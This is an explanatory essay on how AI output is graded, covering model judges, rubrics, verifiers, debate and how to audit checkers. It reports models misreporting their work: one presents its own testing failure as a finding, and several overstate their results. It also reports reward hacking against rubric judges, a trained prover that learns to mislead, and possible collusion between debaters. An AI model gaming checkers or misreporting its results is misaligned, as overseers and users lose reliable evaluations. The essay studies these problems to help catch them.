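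These averages hide the influence of irrelevant factors, such as the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Users can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a conflict as a tie.

Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be more helpful. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues measured how often a model judge preferred answers from one version of GPT-4 to a fixed set of answers. GPT-4 won 23% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. After a statistical correction for length, the figures were 42% and 52%. Asking for more words probably didn't improve the answers as much as the uncorrected scores suggest.

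Model judges may also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked answers from their own model higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. But the study had no physicians' grades for comparison, so in some cases a judge may have preferred its own model's answer because it was better.

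LLM judges don't always prefer their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine favoured other models' output (Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly) and three showed almost no bias.

Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment. A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognize a wrong solution, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answers with how often they wrongly chose answers from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, adjusting for these other mistakes removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still clearly preferred their own answers.

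If a judge is biased towards its own model, users can switch to a judge from another company. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, they need a more capable judge. The earlier study of nine leading judges found that adding more models of the same kind may help little.

Using a judge model from another company does not keep the judge's own preferences from affecting the scores. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them grade the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, although judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Changing a model's character may therefore also change the standard it applies to other models' work.

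### Epoch's test of real work

Epoch AI had its staff, rather than model judges, grade its test of whether AI could do their jobs. The tasks include planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the results against the standard they expect of an employee, using a written list of criteria for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

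Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its report could have convinced a reader who didn't ask why so many answers were missing.

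Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% overstated how useful the work was. Someone would have had to find each mistake before fixing it. The average also covers only tasks that were still difficult for the models, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatically graded benchmarks. Hand grading therefore showed a large difference that did not appear in those benchmarks.

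On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff judged better. Another organization might weigh these qualities differently, but Epoch's staff are the people who would have to use the work. If Epoch had let the models grade themselves, it could have concluded that they were ready to replace employees whose work was still better.

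## How are new checkers built, and what do they miss?

Grading by hand, as Epoch's staff did, is too slow for training, which may require grades for millions of answers. Developers therefore build automatic checkers for work that has no answer key or test suite. For some software, they can write a formal specification. For other work, they score answers against experts' criteria, train models to grade, write programs that compare outputs, or have two models argue in front of a judge.

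### Turning experts' criteria into a score

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. For a chatbot's answer to someone with chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 3 for not advising them to wait until morning. A model judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score by dividing the points earned by the points available. An answer that recommends an ambulance, doesn't ask about duration and doesn't advise waiting gets (5 + 0 + 3)/10 = 0.8. An empty answer gets 0.3, because it doesn't advise waiting.

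HealthBench subtracts points for errors rather than awarding points for avoiding them, so an empty answer gets nothing. Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. PaperBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree that splits a paper's main results into smaller requirements until a judge can answer yes or no to each one. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these yes-or-no items in total, and the score at each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, so adding a new paper requires new expert work.

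Developers can also use rubric scores as training rewards. In the 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way, and it scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall rating.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for what such scores miss. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubric scores for medical questions, then had a panel of three stronger models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

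The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on including something. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

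No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so the panel could be wrong about which were better. But model judges usually favour long answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones when they had no rubric, so a bias towards length can't explain the result.

### Models trained to grade

A *trained verifier* is a model that has learned to grade from examples. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each of thousands of school mathematics problems. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a verifier to predict the marks. On a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier, which had no answer key, picked the one it rated most likely to be right.

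Marking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to work. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. So in 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions. They compared ways of choosing among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 harder problems. A verifier trained on the step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

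Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers have also estimated the labels automatically. They have a model finish a solution several times from each step. If seven of eight attempts from step 3 reach the right answer but only one of eight from step 4 does, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The method can miss an error if the model ignores the bad step and still reaches the right answer.

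Proofs have no final answer to compare with a reference answer. For its 2025 system DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek used experts' scores to train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score. The verifier could earn a reward for the right score even if it made up the faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether they were real.

Trained verifiers can fail on work unlike their training examples, such as the more plausible mistakes of a stronger model.

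### Programs that compare outputs

Scientific software computes answers, so developers can use its output as an answer key. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, from October 2026, an AI agent sees some of a program's inputs and outputs and must write another program that behaves the same way. The checker runs both programs on hidden inputs and compares the results. Categories must match exactly, numbers must agree within a set tolerance, and special functions compare shapes. The checker also looks for shortcuts, such as repeating an output from the examples.

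One task was to design a box with a snap-on lid. The agent saw the design for a box 16 mm high and had to write a program that also worked for a height of 21 mm. Seven of the eight AI models tested produced something like a flat plate, as thick as the box's wall. Their files were valid 3D models, so they would have passed a file-format check.

The developers tuned the checker on 35,873 test cases and then stopped changing it. On 1,200 new cases, its verdict matched the label assigned in advance 99.25% of the time. In a blinded review of 200 of these cases, it agreed with human judgments on 98.0%, wrongly accepting two of 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejecting two of 100 valid ones. With only 100 invalid outputs, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Most errors involved numbers close to the tolerance limit or 3D models that described the same surface with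 different triangles.

Two people spent about 336 hours preparing 500 scientific workflows, or about 40 minutes each, and the software generated six tasks from each. To test whether careful checking mattered, the developers left out the comparison of outputs when selecting tasks. They got 3,348 tasks instead of 3,000, but 8% were invalid. A model trained on this larger set scored 48.3% on a general test of command-line work, compared with 53.6% for one trained on the fully checked set. Differences in the amount of training data may explain part of that gap.

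Like any test based on recorded output, the checker passes an agent that copies an error in the original software and fails one that corrects it.

### Following one disputed step

In *debate*, two AI models argue about an answer and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one model, Alice, says that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, and the other, Bob, says they don't. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £500,000. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and Bob challenges a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

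In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They proved that, in principle, debate lets a judge with limited time decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to include a reply to every possible line of play. In a debate, Alice and Bob can play the game, with Alice moving first, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If a winning strategy exists and Alice plays perfectly, she wins whatever Bob does.

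The judge needs to see very little of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a version called cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a computation with s steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge has to read at most

log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3

bits, most of which say where Bob is pointing. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits.

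These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI reported experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving recalls in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater might suspect that the argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

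*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem for a narrower set of questions, those the honest debater can answer with a step-by-step procedure in a reasonable time. The procedure can include human judgments, as long as small changes in them don't affect the result too much. If those judgments vary at random, the method accepts a right answer at least 60% of the time and a wrong one at most 40% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would reduce the error to about 2%.

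*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers questions without such a procedure. Bob now estimates the chance that each of Alice's claims is true instead of having to find the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and neither side knows which one is wrong. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is only 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. To win, Alice has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

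The same estimates could also make a sound argument with 1,000 steps fail. The proof therefore requires that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed those last two limits. In one example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers meet this condition. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob then checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false statement.

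If Alice has to defend that paper with further claims of the same kind, down to a third level, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim falls to about one in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give Bob a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. Without debate, the judge might have to examine about 970,000 (99<sup>3</sup>) claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it relies only on people's verdicts, with no information about how they reach them.

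Like the spot checks Guan and colleagues proposed, this method needs a robust conclusion. If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if the claim is true.

### Does debate work in practice?

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about short stories that the debaters could quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. A larger comparison by Google DeepMind that year found clear gains when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but mixed results in other cases.

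These experiments used models that are now old. The experiments are also poor tests of the obfuscated arguments problem, because an honest debater can refute many false claims by quoting the story. Irving said in the interview that current models are accurate for only a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours.

A *prover-verifier game* trains the judge as well. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded it for getting a smaller model to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong solutions in others. They then trained the smaller model to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the correct solutions but worse at judging the wrong ones. The method can therefore make correct work easier to check, but it also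 produces a model that is better at misleading people.

In August 2026 Irving debated these issues with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects that aligning systems far more capable than people is "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In a 2022 essay called *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't check the plans of such a system well enough to rely on them safely. He also thought that playing AI systems off against each other would fail once they could reason about each other well enough to cooperate. Two debaters might then agree not to expose each other's errors. Designers of debate try to prevent this by letting only one side win, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. But the theorems show only that an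 honest debater can win if it tries, not that training will produce such a debater.

Irving is more hopeful about research but doesn't claim to have a solution. He told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments remain a problem and that no current method is certain to work on far more capable systems. His organization, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to look for methods. The proofs from 2025 and 2026 give his approach some support, because they removed assumptions that had seemed necessary. They don't refute Yudkowsky, whose doubts also concern what AI companies will do with the results.

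### What happens when a model trains against a checker

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how the quality of answers changes as a checker's scores rise. They used a large model's ratings in place of human preferences, trained smaller models to imitate those ratings, and then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first, then levelled off and often fell.

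They fitted a formula to the large model's score when someone generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model rates highest:

score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the checker. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero when d = 4. Reaching d = 2 means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and reaching d = 4 takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d(α − β log d). With larger checkers trained on more ratings, answers improved more before they began to get worse.

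This decline happens when features such as padding or confident errors raise the checker's score but make the answer worse. Random errors alone wouldn't cause it. If the score were the answer's quality plus random noise, luck would account for part of the highest score, but that answer would still be better than average.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three panel models rejected.

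| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score was still rising, so it didn't reveal the decline. With GPT-OSS-120B, HealthBench scores improved throughout. The better judge helped a lot, but it still gave some credit that the panel rejected. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met half of a two-part criterion, treated implied information as stated, or gave credit for the right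 general topic.

They also found a warning sign that works without another judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. They ran each setting only once, so other runs might not show such a close match.

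In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study gaming by giving a model judge a known bias. If the judge gives extra points for compliments, for example, researchers can see when the model in training starts to flatter it. They can separately measure how easily a model discovers a bias and how much it gains from using it. They also built an AI agent that looks for the start of gaming in training logs. A planted bias is a good test of this agent because the researchers know what it should find, but real judges may have several weaknesses at once.

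Better graders may be enough for a while. Paul Christiano expects them to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### How to audit a new checker

An audit should begin by measuring false acceptance and false rejection separately, on answers from the kind of model the checker will grade. Published figures can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% false acceptance figure is a share of all the medical criteria, including those the answers met, and so is its 6.8% false rejection figure. If the answers failed 70% of the criteria, the judge wrongly accepted about 15% of those failures and wrongly rejected about 23% of the criteria that the answers met. The audit of the scientific software checker avoided this confusion by using 100 valid and 100 invalid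 outputs.

The auditors should then try to get bad answers past the checker. A simple way is to generate 1,000 answers to each question and have experts read the ones with the highest scores. A more demanding test is to train a model against the checker. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes having both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family of models grade the model's answers every 20 training steps, on questions not used in training. If the training judge increasingly accepts criteria that the stronger one rejects, the model is probably gaming the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so people should regrade a sample. The scientific software audit used cases with labels assigned in advance, so its 2% may be too low for outputs from a model trained to get past the checker.

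Finally, the auditors need to ask whether the checker measures the goal or a substitute for it. Answers that score well on HealthBench may not make patients healthier, and a program that matches existing climate software may still predict the climate badly. Auditors can compare the checker's scores with something closer to the goal, such as patients' later health or new climate measurements. These comparisons may be too slow to use in training, but even a small one can show whether higher scores still correspond to better results.

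## Does AI improve fastest where checking is cheapest?

If developers can train a model against a checker, AI should improve fastest on tasks with good checkers that are cheap to run. Wei calls this "verifier's law". He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He argues that with quick, accurate marking, training can adjust a model many times, and the model learns more from each adjustment.

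The law is hard to test as he states it. Nobody has a numerical scale for verifiability, and if AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can say that the task is impossible or needs more time. A more testable version is that, among tasks developers try equally hard to teach, AI improves faster on those with easier and more accurate checks. It would count against this version if AI failed to improve on an easily checked task despite great effort, or improved just as quickly on tasks that are hard to check.

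AI has done well at some tasks that are hard to check and poorly at some that are easy to check. The chatbots of late 2022 could write a fluent essay, which no program can reliably grade, but often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, which any calculator can check. Anyone can also check the factors of a large number with one multiplication, yet nobody has publicly factored the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much internet traffic. Wei's five properties partly explain the factoring example. A wrong guess at a factor doesn't show how close it was, so the task lacks the last property, a continuous reward.

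### Other reasons for uneven progress

Early chatbots wrote well largely because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The internet also contains a lot of code and mathematics, but few records of things like how a manager handled a dispute and what happened afterwards. Commercial demand matters too, because companies pay for help with programming.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but AI companies have also targeted those areas. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program can score it by counting correct classifications. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained models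 for WeirdML's unusual conditions, such as a limit of five attempts. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Data and demand are connected to checking. A developer with a checker can create new training data by keeping only the solutions that pass. Customers may buy more programming help because they can test the code, and that demand gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. Comparing only tasks with equal data and demand would therefore remove part of the effect Wei describes.

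Progress is also easier to see where answers are easy to check. Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks, but he adds that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Anthropic built one of the exceptions, TASTE, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time, only 27 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. TASTE has 92 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way, too large to detect an improvement of a few points. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

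### From proofs to freelance work

Mathematics has the most reliable low-effort check and some of AI's most impressive results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even there, it is hard to measure how much progress has sped up. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, looked at five well-known lists of open problems and counted three problems that people had solved with AI that year. It called this weak evidence of acceleration, though the count predates the larger results of the autumn.

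Freelance work is much harder to check. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture and animation. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in that study succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

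This is strong evidence against the idea that AI barely improves without an automatic check. But the scoring may make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be right, and mistakes in them are independent. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects. If it improves to 91.5% on each part, it completes about 41%. Some parts of a project may also be easy to check, such as the dimensions of a floor plan.

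Whether AI improved faster where checking took less work depends on how one measures improvement. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark marked by tests, rose by about 7 percentage points a month over eight months, while the score on the freelance projects, which went from 2.5% to 41.3%, rose by about 3. In relative terms, the freelance score grew faster, by about a quarter each month compared with about a sixth for the programming score.

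Completing a defined project is also easier than doing a whole job. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can make a new discovery in machine learning. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

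On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let luck raise their scores, so people had to recheck the work. Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training did better but still didn't match the human technique.

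These models failed even though a computer could score each method. But every score required a training run and depended partly on luck, so the task lacked two of Wei's properties, speed and low noise, and his law would predict slow progress. The results fit equally well with the view that models are poor at finding new ideas. Epoch AI has also tried only one discovery so far.

### Choosing experiments

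*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of research: deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Each of the eight AI research tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

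The main measure is how efficiently a model uses processor time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, regardless of processor time, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

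Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. To measure how much this helps, they hid the scoring method for four tasks and gave two models only a general description of the goal. The table shows the multipliers.

| | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model compared with older | 8 times | About 9 times |

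Hiding the score cut both multipliers by half or slightly more, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The newer model's advantage over the older one was about the same whether or not the score was hidden. A missing checker therefore seems to lower performance without slowing improvement, at least between these two models.

One reason may be that the models built substitutes for the missing checker. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its ideas on part of its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test. Some of the improvement on hard-to-check tasks may therefore come from models getting better at making checks.

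None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive on such tasks. TasteVal also gives everyone the problem, so it can't show who would choose better problems.

### Will less checkable skills keep up?

In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that less checkable skills would follow a different curve from mathematics and programming and level off lower. In an interview with Rob Wiblin the following month, he gave broader reasons for doubting that gains in one area will spread to everything else. He said current models may be able to improve AI by making small changes and keeping what works, but they haven't shown that they can produce rare creative ideas. They can prove a given mathematical statement, but people may still have to decide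 which statements are interesting. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, for example, nobody knew how to ask the questions it answers.

Ord also thinks models learn to give answers that users find convincing. As models get better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, their answers may become vaguer instead of more accurate. If so, people's ratings would keep rising after the models' skill had levelled off.

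Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a different pattern in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June. They write that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". They acknowledge large gaps in choosing goals and say that more computing power and data may not produce great research judgment. But they think models may learn research taste the way they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a time.

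Part of their evidence is that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But an open-ended task isn't necessarily hard to check. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. Engineers could then confirm the answer by changing that setting.

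Another Anthropic test, which comes closer to testing judgment, asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that models have better judgment than researchers. The judge may also share the other Claude models' preferences.

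Making training code run faster is a task with an automatic check, and Claude's average speed-up on it rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. That rise and the rise from 51% to 64% have no common scale, so "the same curve" can mean only that both are going up.

### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

A more direct way to study transfer is to train a model on checkable questions and test it on open-ended ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. Another was trained on conversation with a reward model, which had learned to predict human preferences and was never given a correct answer. The last column of the table shows how often a model judge preferred each copy's answers to a fixed set of answers, adjusted for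 length.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics helped with conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3% on conversation. This resembles the lower plateau that Ord expects.

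The rest of the table fits Wei's claim less well, because training without any correct answers improved mathematics almost as much as training with a checker. The checker had a clearer advantage only on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize good reasoning. If so, a developer can sometimes replace an exact check with a learned one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies the same idea to writing and tries to learn a reward that recognizes expert work. Without a reliable check, models trained to write tend to produce fluent but poor text.

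The experiment holds the amount of data and the training method fixed, which comparisons between whole industries can't do. But it used models far smaller than the leading ones and trained them for only a few hours. The conversation test also measures a model judge's preferences, which favors the copy that trained on predicted preferences.

Ord's prediction and Anthropic's description of progress so far could both be right, because two skills can rise together for years before one levels off. Suppose both start at a score of 2 and would double every six months if nothing limited them, but one has a maximum score of 100 and the other 50. On a standard S-shaped curve, they would score about 14 and 12.5 after 18 months, a difference too small for a test like TASTE to detect. They would score about 57 and 36 after three years, and about 91 and 48 after four and a half.
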